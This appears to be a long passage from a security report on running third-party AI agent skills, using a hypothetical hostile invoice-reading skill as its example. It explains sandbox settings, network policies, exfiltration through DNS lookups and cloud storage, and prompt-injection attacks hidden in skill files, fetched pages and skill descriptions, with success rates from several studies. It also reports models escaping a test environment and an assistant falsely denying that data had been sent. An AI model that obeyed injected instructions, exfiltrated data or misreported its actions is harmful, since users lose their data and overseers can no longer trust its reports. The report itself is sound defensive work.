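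Anthropic concludes from this and other incidents that the established components it used, such as gVisor and the hypervisors, held, while its own code around them failed. Outside evidence mostly supports this. BeyondTrust got data out of AgentCore without breaking Firecracker, and Check Point found a route between ChatGPT containers through an internal package service. Three reported flaws in Claude Code arose because it processed a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the folder.

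Home-made code is less clearly the cause than Anthropic suggests. Its proxy applied the allowlist correctly, and a standard proxy with the same list would have allowed the same upload. Anthropic fixed the problem by writing more custom code, a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. Docker is as established as any component here, yet some of the tools that Pasquini and colleagues broke had given their containers access to Docker's own controls. In most of these cases, somebody had granted more access than the task needed, and standard software applied those permissions as configured.

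Established components also have flaws. Pasquini and colleagues cite a 2022 Linux kernel vulnerability as a possible way out of a container, and Anthropic can count only the failures that someone noticed. A later section covers tests of whether current models can break these boundaries. A practical approach for builders is to use an off-the-shelf isolation boundary and spend most of their review time on permissions, folders and interfaces.

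### What isolation costs

A sandbox costs little for light work. Real Python lists an OpenAI container at $0.03 per session with 1 GB of memory and $1.92 with 64 GB. Isolation can also save effort. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84% because the agent could do more without asking.

The larger drawback of a strict sandbox is that it limits what a skill can do. In a *Feature request* on OpenAI's community forum, a user asked for ChatGPT skills to be able to make web requests, with each skill declaring its destinations and secrets in advance. Without this, developers whose skills need the network have to build and host a separate MCP app, which moves the data to their own servers. A strict sandbox can therefore push developers towards a less restricted setup, and allowing a reviewed list of destinations may be safer overall than blocking all network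 access. The proposal would also add a declaration of destinations and secrets, which the SKILL.md format lacks.

A company can't run its monitoring software inside a hosted container, and the evidence there is lost when the container disappears. When an OpenAI container expires, only a snapshot of its metadata remains. Useful logs therefore have to be exported from the sandbox while the skill is still running.

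The agent loop can record every command and its output, but that record is not enough. Pasquini and colleagues found that a compromised sandbox could be used for other purposes without any sign in the loop or the user interface. The loop's log would show nothing unusual about invoice-reader, but a log of network traffic, kept at a proxy outside the sandbox, would show the attempt to contact the author's server. OpenAI advises developers to record both the hosts the code requested and the destinations it actually reached.

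Customers of a finished product depend on what the provider chooses to show them. OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT* describes a page where business administrators can find each skill's owner, number of users and recent use. Some can also review skill events and the related conversations through a compliance service. This would help a company find out who had used invoice-reader once it learned the skill was malicious.

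Logs need protection too. Goel points out that error messages can contain keys, and a full record of invoice-reader's output is a second copy of the invoices. Customers who run Anthropic's agents in their own sandboxes are responsible for retaining, redacting and deleting these logs.

### A configuration for invoice-reader

Invoice-reader's advertised job requires no internet access, no account and no file besides the invoice, so a provider can block nearly all access without breaking the skill. The settings below assume that the skill is hostile and that the provider serves many customers from the same machines. If the bookkeeper later wants live exchange rates, the provider can allow one destination through a proxy outside the sandbox without changing the other settings.

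| Choice | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | A microVM, or gVisor where microVMs are not available | A flaw in the Linux kernel should not give a stranger's code the host |
| Lifetime | New for each conversation; destroy it at the end or after 20 idle minutes | An altered file or planted program cannot affect the next batch of invoices |
| Other skills | A separate container for each skill inside the microVM | Invoice-reader cannot casually read what a payroll skill leaves behind |
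| Privileges | An ordinary user account, no extra powers, a filter on system calls | Extracting text from a PDF needs nothing more |
| Files in | Copies of the skill's folder and the one invoice, both read-only | The script cannot copy files that are not there |
| Files out | One results file, which the loop copies out and treats as plain text | A shared folder could let the skill change the loop's own code or settings |
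| Credentials and cloud role | None | The skill has nothing to log in to |
| Network | None, including name lookups | Reading a local file needs no connection, and name lookups can carry data out |
| Agent loop | Outside the microVM, with no way to run commands elsewhere | The script cannot read the chat, and no injected prompt can switch the sandbox off |
| Control interfaces | Unreachable from the sandbox, with a login for every caller | Code inside the sandbox should not be able to give orders to the software that manages it |
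| Logs | Commands, outputs and refused connections, stored outside with a deletion date | The container's own records vanish, and any attempt to connect is a warning sign in a skill that needs no network |

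## Closing the channels for remote control and data theft

The network setting in that table does the most to protect the bookkeeper's data. If a sandbox has no route to the outside, invoice-reader's script can read every invoice but cannot send any of them out. Such a sandbox is hard to build. Between September 2025 and March 2026, researchers reported ways to get data out of two commercial sandboxes that OpenAI and Amazon had described as closed. In both cases, the data left through a service that the sandbox used for ordinary work.

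### What remote control needs

Command and control requires code running on the target, a way to receive commands, a way to send back results, and time. On a laptop without a sandbox, invoice-reader has all four, since an ordinary web connection carries traffic in both directions and a program that starts with the computer can wait for months.

Moving a skill to a cloud provider does not stop its code from running, because running the script is the service the provider offers. Even a sandbox without third-party skills contains a lot of third-party software. BeyondTrust counted more than 270 third-party packages in Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter. If an attacker tampered with one of them, it could open a channel for remote control or data theft as soon as a program loaded it.

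A short-lived sandbox reduces the time an attacker has to control malicious code, because code in a container that ends with the session cannot receive later commands. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* lists limits on task length and on the use of a single container among its protections against "loops of malicious activity". But newer products weaken this protection. According to Anthropic, Claude Cowork sessions in the cloud continue after the user closes the laptop, and scheduled tasks can start when none of the user's devices is online. If a scheduled task used invoice-reader every Monday, the script would run in a clean sandbox each week, but it could also try again to contact its author.

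The network policy determines whether an attacker's orders can get in and results can get out. Blocking incoming connections achieves little, because compromised code usually opens the connection itself and reads its orders in the reply. An attacker can also send orders by publishing a new version of the skill, if the provider installs updates automatically, or by changing a web page that the model fetches (covered in the next section).

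A malicious script needs less to steal data than to give an attacker remote control. The skill's author can write the instructions into the script before publishing it, so the script needs only a way to send data out and a few seconds to run.

### Five network policies

Providers offer roughly five levels of network access. The table shows what each would mean for invoice-reader.

| Policy | What the script can contact | Main remaining risk |
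|---|---|---|
| No network | Nothing outside the sandbox | Name lookups or internal services that the operator left open |
| Package registries only | Public libraries of software | Attackers can publish there, and some registries accept uploads |
| Allowlist | Named destinations | Every function of each named service |
| Filtering proxy | Certain kinds of request to named destinations | Gaps in the rules, and data hidden in permitted requests |
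| Open access | The whole internet | The script can send anything to anyone |

Registry access lets a skill install, say, a missing PDF library, but an attacker can also use it to bring in malicious code. For example, invoice-reader's author can publish a package, have the script install it, and change the package later. Registry access may also let a script send data out, because Anthropic's list of package managers includes GitHub, where anyone with an account can publish files. Whether a script could upload an invoice there depends on how strictly the provider filters requests.

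A provider can reduce this risk by fetching packages itself. In January 2026, Willison found that ChatGPT's container could install packages through an internal OpenAI proxy although it could not make outbound requests (*ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, 2026). With this setup, the script never contacts the public registry, but many sandboxes share the proxy. Containers belonging to different ChatGPT accounts could communicate through such a service, as an earlier section described. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models the company was evaluating escaped a test environment through a permitted internal service and then compromised Hugging Face's systems.

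A plain allowlist checks only where a request is going, whereas a filtering proxy also checks what the request would do. One common rule restricts the HTTP method, which distinguishes fetching a page from submitting data. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes settings that restrict both domains and methods for Codex, the company's coding agent. Allowing only fetches blocks ordinary uploads, but a script can still send data out by putting it in the address it fetches.

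To prevent data theft, ChatGPT restricts the web addresses its tools can fetch. When Willison tried to make its file-download tool fetch an address with text he had added, the tool refused because the address had not appeared in the conversation. A separate web tool accepted a short constructed address but blocked a longer one that contained earlier prompts. Willison thought the design was safe but wondered whether it would withstand an experienced security researcher.

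A proxy can inspect encrypted requests only if it decrypts them, so it handles the user's data in readable form and needs protection of its own. It should also run where the skill's code can't change it. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that all outgoing traffic in cloud sessions passes through a proxy that the sandbox cannot reconfigure or bypass. The sandbox also cannot reach private networks, Anthropic's internal systems, or the internal addresses where cloud machines get their credentials.

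### What the main products allow

The default network access for code that runs on the provider's servers differs by product and subscription, and some defaults have changed within months. The table lists the defaults.

| Product | Default | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API | None, and no package installation | September 2026 |
| Claude: Free, Pro and Max | Approved package sources | May 2026 |
| Claude: Team | Off, or package managers only (see below) | May 2026 |
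| Claude: Enterprise | Off | October 2026 |
| ChatGPT, ordinary chat | None | August 2026 |
| ChatGPT Work | Apparently open to all domains | August 2026 |
| Codex cloud | On during set-up, off while the agent works | Undated |
| Google's managed agents | Confirm with Google | Undated |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | A firewall with a recommended allowlist | Undated |

Owners of Claude Team and Enterprise accounts can set network access to none, package managers only, package managers plus named domains, or all domains except those on a legal blocklist. Anthropic's help page lists the Team default as off in one passage and as on for package managers in another, so owners should check the setting.

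Switching off the sandbox's network access does not fully prevent a misled model from sending customers' data to outside servers, although Anthropic tells customers that it "eliminates this risk entirely". The setting does not cover web search, the web fetch tool or MCP connectors, which work outside the sandbox. Anthropic limits web fetch to search results and addresses that the user has shared, and lets owners turn off web search separately. A company that wants no outgoing traffic has to review all three, because a connected mailbox would still work with the sandbox's network access off.

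**ChatGPT.** OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* states that the Python environment cannot make web requests or call outside services. *ChatGPT 5.6 uses the offline Python/shell sandbox to do HTTP requests*, a user's August 2026 report on OpenAI's forum, adds that the sandbox in ordinary chat cannot look up domain names either. Skills used in ordinary chat probably have the same limits. OpenAI lets administrators control who may create, upload, share and install skills, but lists no network setting for skills. The *Feature request* described earlier asked for one.

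ChatGPT Work, an agent product that OpenAI announced in July 2026, allows much more network access. Simon Willison tested it for *Understanding ChatGPT Work* (2026). According to the summary by news.baeke.info (2026), its code environment could download software from GitHub, install packages and contact outside services, with every domain apparently open by default. Skills that a company approved for ordinary chat may therefore be unsafe in Work.

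OpenAI also offers an optional setting for people who handle sensitive data. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting limits browsing to cached pages, stops ChatGPT from retrieving images from the web, and disables agent mode and file downloads. Image retrieval is blocked because fetching an image sends its host a request that can carry data. The mode does not stop malicious instructions from entering the conversation, and it does not affect Codex. In company workspaces, administrators decide separately which connected apps remain available.

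The security vendor PromptArmor reports in *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* that Codex cloud has internet access during start-up, for example to install packages, but not while the agent works, unless the user changes the setting. A malicious package can run code during installation, so start-up deserves the same scrutiny as the skill.

Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes a sandbox where skills are folders and the agent can run shell commands and edit files. Shell commands can send data anywhere the network allows, so customers should confirm the default network access before adding a third-party skill. They should ask separately about the consumer Gemini app.

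GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which writes code, has a firewall that GitHub says is meant to limit data leaks caused by the agent's mistakes or by malicious instructions. The firewall always allows the addresses Copilot needs to work with GitHub. GitHub's firewall settings do not apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is a separate product.

### How data left through name lookups

Programs usually refer to a server by name, and the Domain Name System (DNS) translates the name into a numerical address. A program looks up a name by sending it to a resolver, a service that the network's operator usually provides. If the resolver doesn't have the answer, it passes the question on until it reaches the server responsible for that domain, which the domain's owner controls.

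The name in a DNS lookup is text, so it can carry a message. A script can encode part of an invoice as the beginning of a name under the attacker's domain and look up that name. The attacker's server receives the text, and its answer can carry a few characters back. The resolver contacts that server on the script's behalf, so a firewall that blocks the script's own connections doesn't stop the exchange.

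Check Point Research found that ChatGPT's code environment blocked ordinary connections but still allowed domain name lookups, which left an unintended path out. Check Point suggests that criminals could present the malicious prompt as a productivity tip or a trick for unlocking paid features, giving users a reason to accept odd-looking text.

The researchers also built a custom GPT that posed as a personal doctor. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that one person configures with instructions and files for others to use, much like a skill. A test user uploaded lab results, described some symptoms and received a normal-looking assessment, while the researchers' server received the patient's name and the assessment. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not.

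ChatGPT normally shows the destination and the data, and asks for approval, before a custom GPT sends anything to an outside service, but it did not do so here. Check Point attributes this to the model operating as if the code environment could not send data, so it did not treat the lookups as a transfer. The approval step covered only the route its designers knew about. Because the model can fail to recognize a transfer, a provider investigating a leak should rely on network logs and not on the assistant's answers.

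The lookups worked in both directions, so the researchers could also run commands in the container and read the results. These commands bypassed the chat and therefore the model's safety checks. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. Check Point published its findings on 30 March.

Amazon took longer to close the same gap in AgentCore Code Interpreter. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had advertised the service's Sandbox mode as providing "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust reported on 1 September 2025 that name lookups could still leave the sandbox, and AWS reproduced the finding within three days. AWS asked for a full demonstration of two-way control, which BeyondTrust supplied in October.

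AWS deployed a fix on 1 November but told the researchers on 17 November that it had rolled the fix back and was working on a better one. On 23 December it said it would change the documentation instead of fixing the flaw, which it nevertheless rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity. BeyondTrust published its research on 16 March 2026, and AWS closed the route in mid-April.

AWS left name lookups open because Sandbox mode allows access to S3, Amazon's file storage service, and programs find S3 by name. In March it maintained that the service was working as intended. It recommended VPC mode, which runs the code inside a private network that the customer configures, to anyone who needed complete isolation. An expert could use that option, but a customer who had relied on the original description had no reason to look for it.

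Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* quotes Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, who concluded that "perimeter controls are architecturally insufficient" for AI agents that run code. The April fix is evidence against the strong version of that claim, because AWS now answers lookups only for S3 names, which stopped this attack without any change to the model. But the fix left S3 reachable, and researchers soon found a way to use it.

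### How many lookups a theft takes

Name lookups are a narrow channel, and a provider can estimate how visible a theft would be. BeyondTrust's demonstration put at most 60 encoded characters into each lookup. The encoding uses four characters for every three bytes of data, so 60 characters carry 45 bytes. A 1 MB scanned invoice therefore takes about 22,200 lookups:

1,000,000 bytes ÷ 45 bytes per lookup ≈ 22,200 lookups

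Longer names could carry more data, which might cut the number of lookups to a third or a quarter. But a program that reads PDFs would still be making thousands of lookups to one unfamiliar domain, and anyone who checks the logs should notice.

A thief who wants only the important facts needs far fewer lookups. A line with the supplier, the amount, the due date and a bank account number takes about 90 bytes, or two lookups, so summaries of 500 invoices would take about 1,000. Invoice-reader suits this because its advertised job is to reduce a long document to a few valuable fields. In the ChatGPT case, the model did the condensing, and the patient's name and assessment were worth more to a thief than the full laboratory report.

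Alarms based on volume therefore catch only large thefts. An alarm set at 100 lookups per session would let out 4,500 bytes, about two pages of plain text, without a warning. Limiting the rate of lookups has a similar weakness. At one lookup per second, a sandbox that lasts 20 minutes could send out 54,000 bytes, too little for a large scanned document but enough for the text of many invoices.

For a skill that needs no network, the right threshold is a single lookup, and the simplest control is to give the sandbox no resolver. This also works for skills that need the network, because a script can send the proxy a request with the destination's hostname, and the proxy can check the allowlist and look up the address itself.

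### Allowed services as exits

Blocking unknown destinations doesn't help if the attacker can use a permitted one. After AWS closed the lookup route, code in Sandbox mode still had access to S3, where millions of AWS customers store files in containers called buckets. *Global S3*, by the security firm Sonrai Security, found that the code could read from and write to other organisations' buckets, including one that an attacker had set up. An attacker could leave commands in that bucket and collect the results there.

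The code needed no AWS permissions of its own to do this. Giving a code interpreter no cloud role, as recommended in the previous section, still protects the customer's stored files but does not close this channel. Anything the user uploads for analysis could leave through it.

Unlike the lookups, this is a documented feature. Sonrai calls it intended behaviour, not a vulnerability, because AWS cannot know which buckets each customer needs and a new restriction could break legitimate work. The firm recommends VPC mode with a policy that names the permitted buckets. Its reasoning is fair to AWS, but the default is poor for third-party skills. A provider that builds on Sandbox mode has to treat it as connected to the outside, despite its name.

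The Claude Cowork leak described in the previous section used the same kind of exit, because the address that Cowork needed for its own requests also accepted file uploads from anyone with an Anthropic account. That sandbox ran on the user's desktop, so the case is weak evidence about the strength of server-side isolation, but it shows that an allowlist can let stolen files out through an approved address.

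Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist as a "capability grant", meaning that allowing a domain allows everything a program can do there. Reviewers should therefore consider what an attacker with an ordinary account could do with a service, not just its reputation. A skill may be able to send data out through any service that lets people upload files, publish pages, send messages or make it fetch other addresses. PromptArmor raises this objection to the "Common dependencies" allowlist in Codex cloud, and says that attacks demonstrated by researchers still work there. PromptArmor sells security products, so it has an interest in the warning, but S3 and Anthropic's API show that it is plausible.

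Anthropic's replacement proxy, which rejects an attacker's key, also blocks the request options that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address. Anthropic put the proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine because its servers could not distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. The code that the proxy is meant to restrict runs in the same virtual machine, so an attacker who took full control of that machine might be able to interfere with the proxy.

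A provider that hosts the sandbox can avoid this weakness because it knows which sandbox sent each request and can check the request from outside. In Cowork's cloud sessions, the proxy runs outside the sandbox, the only tokens inside the sandbox expire within hours, and connector tokens never enter it. Customers of any hosted service should still ask whether its proxy rejects keys from other accounts, since short-lived tokens don't stop a skill from bringing its own key.

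### Opening one destination for invoice-reader

Suppose the bookkeeper starts receiving invoices in foreign currencies and wants invoice-reader to convert them. Adding an exchange-rate website to the allowlist would let the script contact every part of that site, including any form that accepts text. A filtering proxy can instead restrict the script to fetching one fixed address with a blank for the currency code, and reject any code that isn't on a list.

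With about 180 currencies available, each request can carry less than 8 bits, compared with 360 bits in a 60-character lookup. Sending the 90-byte invoice summary this way would take nearly 100 requests, and only an attacker who could see the requests arriving at the exchange-rate service would receive it. If the proxy also allowed only five requests per session, the theft would take about 20 sessions.

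The provider can remove even that channel by downloading the day's rates itself and copying them into the sandbox as a file. This works for any information that is the same for all users, such as tax rates or postal codes. It is harder when a skill must look up something specific to the user's document, such as whether a supplier's tax number is valid. The request then has to contain data from the invoice, and the provider must decide whether to trust the service that receives it.

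Administrators who use allowlists also need a plan for when a permitted service turns out to be a route for data theft. In Claude Cowork, changes to network settings apply only to new sessions. An administrator who removed a domain during an attack would also have to end the sessions already running, because they could still reach it.

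## Attacks on the model's reasoning that a sandbox does not stop

The controls described so far restrict what invoice-reader's script can do, but the skill's author also wrote instructions for the model. Suppose a provider runs the skill in a perfect sandbox, where no code or traffic can escape and the container holds one invoice and no passwords. In SKILL.md, the author instructs the model to forward the past month's supplier emails to an "accounts archive", supposedly to match invoices with payments. The bookkeeper has connected a mailbox. If the model complies, it requests a forwarding action, the agent loop passes the request to the mail connector, and the mail service delivers the messages to the skill's author. The sandbox cannot block this because the emails never enter it.

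This is an attack on the model's reasoning. It changes what the model reads, and so what it decides, without breaking any software.

### Why isolation does not reach the instructions

A skill works only if its text leaves the sandbox and enters the model's context. The model then acts through connectors, web tools, stored memory and its reply to the user, which are all outside the sandbox too.

Engineers solved a similar problem with hostile input to databases by sending the command and the user's data through separate channels, so that the database can never run the data as a command. Li and colleagues draw this comparison and point out that skills have no such separation. Many defences against prompt injection try to recreate it by marking outside text with special delimiters, training the model to ignore instructions in tool results, or searching for commands in places that should hold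 only data. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Skill-Inject* that these defences fail for a skill file because every line is meant to be an instruction, so the defender has to work out which instructions are bad.

A stricter defence derives a fixed plan from the user's request before the model reads anything untrusted. That conflicts with the purpose of skills, which is to add steps the user did not spell out.

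Bad instructions can also look ordinary. Sharing a summary with colleagues is fine when the document is public but leaks information when it is confidential. Some firms want their supplier mail copied to an archive, and you can't tell from the wording of invoice-reader's instruction who reads mail sent to that address.

Isolation still weakens several of these attacks. The table assumes a sandbox with no network access, a new container for each session, and an assistant with a connected mailbox.

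| Attack | What isolation removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile instructions in the skill | Commands that wipe the user's files, install malware or upload data from the sandbox | Actions the model takes through connectors |
| Hostile text in a script's output or a web page | Pages the script would have fetched itself | Text in the user's documents and in pages the assistant's web tool opens |
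| Descriptions written to win selection | Nothing | The skill gets tasks, and the data that comes with them |
| Remote instructions changed after review | Programs the script would have downloaded | New instructions that the web tool fetches |
| Advice to use bad software | Damage from packages installed in the sandbox | Software that the user installs elsewhere |
| False or slanted answers | Nothing | The whole attack |
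| Entries in the assistant's memory | Files left in the container | Entries in a memory service outside it |
| Harmless skills that do harm together | Combinations that need a network or the user's own files | Combinations that work through the model and a connector |

### Hostile instructions in the skill file

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) uses "instruction channel" to mean malicious directives in the text that an agent reads and follows. Public marketplaces already contain examples. The scan by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, matched 31 skills with instructions hidden in places such as comments or invisible characters, 23 with text meant to override other instructions, and 18 that directed the model to send its context elsewhere, often under the guise of logging or backup. These are pattern matches and may include harmless skills.

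Skill-Inject measures how often agents obey malicious instructions inserted into skills. Schmotz and colleagues added such instructions to the ordinary guidance in 23 skills, for jobs such as document processing and payments. Thirty of the insertions called for actions no agent should ever take, such as encrypting the user's files for ransom. Another 41 called for actions whose harm depends on context, such as uploading a copy of each edited document to a server. The researchers paired the insertions with user tasks to make 202 test cases, which they ran in OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, coding agents that normally run on a developer's own machine.

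Without any security guidance, the agents carried out between 41.0% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the context-dependent instructions. Those figures overstate the failure, because uploading a backup is not clearly wrong when nobody has forbidden it. The team therefore also tested the agents with a written policy that prohibited the action, and with one that authorised it. The averages for three of the models (GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 mini) were:

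| Policy in the system prompt | Instruction carried out |
|---|---|
| None | 46.8% |
| Action prohibited | 26.1% |
| Action authorised | 43.1% |

The second row matters to providers that rely on a firm system prompt, because agents there still did the forbidden thing about a quarter of the time. Agents with explicit permission complied only 17 percentage points more often than agents under an explicit ban, so they weighed permission poorly whether they had it or not.

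Models varied more in how often they carried out the plainly harmful instructions, from 8.5% for Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. An attacker can also try several versions. When the researchers placed each instruction at five positions in the file, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 66.7% of the instructions at least once, compared with 46.3% in single runs, although the two figures come from different sets of instructions. Changing the user's request made little difference.

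Jia, Liao and colleagues (2026) automated the attacker's work in *SkillJect*. One model rewrote a harmless skill to include a malicious script, and a second used the skill for an ordinary task. A third checked whether the script ran and diagnosed any failure, and the first model used the diagnosis to write a better version. The team started with 100 real skills from ClawHub and tested them in Claude Code with four models.

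Malicious commands written openly into SKILL.md never worked. When the commands were in a separate script that the instructions presented as a necessary set-up step, the script ran in 80.7% of tests on average, from 47.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97.2% with GLM-4.7. Results in OpenClaw were almost the same. On a subset of 30 skills with newer models, the rate fell to 28.7% for GPT-5.4 and 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, but stayed above 90%, about three times as high, for DeepSeek-V4-flash, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was long out of date, wrote the attacks, so the attacker did not need an advanced model.

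Open commands failed completely here, while many of Skill-Inject's plainly harmful ones succeeded, seemingly because Schmotz and colleagues had disguised them as routine guidance. Using the same skills and scripts, Jia and colleagues got a 32.3% success rate with Skill-Inject's hand-written wording and 69.1% with their own.

Both teams tested local coding agents, so only some of their findings apply to a hosted assistant. SkillJect counted an attack as successful if the hidden script ran. Running a script achieves little on a provider's servers, because the sandbox exists to run untrusted scripts, and invoice-reader's author could put the same commands in the extraction script without persuading the model of anything. Schmotz and colleagues list 76 attacks by category. Twenty-seven delete data, block services, install malware or leave a backdoor, and a disposable sandbox removes most of that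 damage. Another 26 steal data, and their success depends on which routes out of the sandbox are open. The sandbox does not stop the 19 that bias the agent's output.

The finding that models often follow a plausible instruction in a skill, even when a written policy forbids it, still applies here. Neither team tested an assistant with a locked-down sandbox and a connected mailbox, so 26.1% is not an estimate of the chance that invoice-reader's forwarding request would succeed.

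### Hostile text in output and fetched pages

People other than the skill's author can also put text in front of the model. A PDF invoice, for example, can contain words that a human reader never notices. Even an honest invoice-reading skill would extract those words and return them with the amounts, so the supplier, or someone impersonating the supplier, could address the model directly.

Skills that read the web expose their users to many more potential attackers. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports that 17.7% of the skills on ClawHub, and 9% of the 100 most popular on skills.sh, fetch untrusted third-party content. An attacker who can edit or comment on a page that a skill fetches can put instructions in the model's input without changing the skill.

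A provider can defend better against instructions in a script's output than against instructions in the skill's own text. The agent loop can identify which text came from a tool and label it as data, and the model can be trained to ignore instructions in that text. A malicious author can undermine this defence by telling the model in SKILL.md to follow any "processing notes" that the script returns. The label then conflicts with an instruction from the skill.

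Script output is also hard to review in advance. Invoice-reader's SKILL.md would look harmless, and its script could return a clean table for every invoice a reviewer tries, adding its processing notes only when an invoice's total exceeds €50,000.

### Descriptions that win the selection

Most of a skill's text has no effect until the model chooses that skill, and the model chooses based on descriptions written by the skills' developers. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) tests how the wording of these descriptions affects the choice. It adds one sentence to the description of each of 100 skills: an exaggerated claim of ability, a commanding phrase, a claim of recent maintenance or a claim of trustworthiness. The model then chooses between the original and the altered copy. Because the two do the same job, any preference for the copy comes from the wording.

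A skill description that openly demands selection is easy to spot. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler attack. It adjusts both the skill's description and a reusable prompt, of the kind people copy from prompt marketplaces, so that the two match unusually well. Neither text contains anything that looks like an order. Across eight models and four kinds of task, the attack raised the share of requests that went to the attacker's skill from 15.2% to 63.5%.

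In a matched comparison, an explicit demand won more selections than the subtle version (83.3% against 73.5%), but human reviewers blocked it far more often (in 91.4% of their judgments against 2.9%). Two automated filters for prompt injection cut the subtle version's success rate to about 47%, but they also blocked between a quarter and three-eighths of the unaltered inputs, which is too many for everyday use.

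The attack works only if the victim has installed the skill and also pastes in a prompt that the attacker wrote. Without that prompt, the skill's author controls the description but has to guess the request. Li and colleagues' claim that the author controls both sides of the match between request and description is therefore true only when the user copies such a prompt. Wang and colleagues also tested only whether the skill was selected, not what a malicious skill would do afterwards.

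For the bookkeeper, skill selection matters most when several installed skills could handle a document. The model might choose invoice-reader for a contract or a payslip because its description covers "financial documents", and the sandbox would then pass the file to a hostile script.

An attacker can also use a skill's description, which enters the context at the start of every session whether or not the model selects the skill. When Schmotz and colleagues added a sentence to the description to support the malicious line in the body, the average attack success rate under a prohibiting policy rose from 26.1% to 43.7%, almost the rate for agents with neither the policy nor the added sentence.

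### Instructions that change after review

A reviewer can read everything in a skill's folder and still miss the attack if the folder links to instructions elsewhere. The security firm AIR showed this in June 2026 with a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build a web page using Stitch, Google's design tool. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR submitted the skill to a repository of 156 skills with around 36,000 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so it appeared to share the repository's reputation. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

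The skill told the agent to install Google's software by following the documentation at a web address that belonged to AIR. The skill itself contained no malicious line, and the link at first led to the genuine documentation. Every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, rated the skill safe. Once people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, which let the firm count its victims.

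AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents. Nobody else has confirmed the figure, and the firm was launching its own managed marketplace for skills at the time. The method is easier to verify. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the submission on GitHub and found the file still public in September. He judges that almost every line would suit a legitimate skill for new software, including the advice to trust the documentation over the model's own memory and not to bother the user with installation details, and that only the address was wrong.

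Pinning the skill to a reviewed version would not have helped, because AIR changed a page outside the skill's folder and a pinned copy would still have fetched the new text. Pinning is a sensible precaution in general, and it would have stopped the July campaign on skills.sh, where the attacker altered files in the skill itself.

*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills load code or instructions from remote addresses that nobody can verify, compared with 21% of the malicious skills in its sample. The practice is a warning sign, but honest authors do it too, and they may lose control of the address. AIR later said it had registered dead links that 925 skills relied on, which gave it control of about 134,000 agents. That claim comes from an investor's announcement, Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air*, so it deserves at least as much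 caution as the paper's figures.

A sandbox with no network access would have stopped AIR's script both from being downloaded and from sending the address out. But instructions to the model on a web page don't need to be downloaded into the sandbox. If the assistant's web tool opens the link, they enter the context and can direct the model to use the mail connector instead of running a script. Anthropic's fetch tool opens only search results and URLs the user has shared, and a rule like that should block a link that appears only in a skill file. Providers without such a rule rely on the model's judgment.

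### Remote control without an implant

Links that the model reloads at each use also give an attacker some of the functions of a command and control channel. Suppose invoice-reader's instructions tell the model to check a web page for the "current tax rules" before each invoice. The attacker can put commands on that page for the model to carry out, without needing any code of their own, and get the results back in a forwarded email. The channel lasts for as long as the skill stays installed.

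A skill's author could ask for supplier emails in March and payroll messages in April by editing one page that the assistant reads. Destroying the container after each session does not prevent this, because the attack does not need a program to keep running between sessions. A malware scanner would find nothing on the provider's servers or the bookkeeper's laptop.

The public skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, already works this way. It begins by checking for a newer version and downloading the instruction file again. Whoever controls the website therefore decides what every agent with the skill reads next, regardless of the current operators' intentions. On a laptop, the new file overwrites the old one. In a hosted container, the change would disappear when the session ended, but the next session would download it again if the network policy allowed it.

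This channel is much less useful to an attacker than real malware. Malware can check for orders every few seconds, whereas a skill that the bookkeeper uses once each working day gives the attacker about 20 chances a month. A scheduled task would run the skill at reliable times without the bookkeeper present. The model may also refuse an order, and wording that worked last month can fail after a model update. The web tool's log will show repeated visits to the same unfamiliar page, which the provider can investigate.

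### Advice that leads to bad software

A misled model can do damage through its advice alone. Programmers often let an assistant choose a project's software packages, which are ready-made libraries of code. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a skill could make an assistant recommend a package of the attacker's choice during ordinary programming work. They call this dependency steering.

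The study loaded altered skills into five openly available models and counted how often the attacker's package appeared in the generated code, installation commands or dependency list. The simple attack wrote a recommendation for the package directly into the skill. The stronger attack used other models to search for persuasive wording, often in the style of a company security rule, and to reuse what had worked before. The table gives the results for machine-written requests based on popular Python packages.

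| Model | Direct recommendation | Optimised wording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 79% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 67% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 61% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 88% | 100% |

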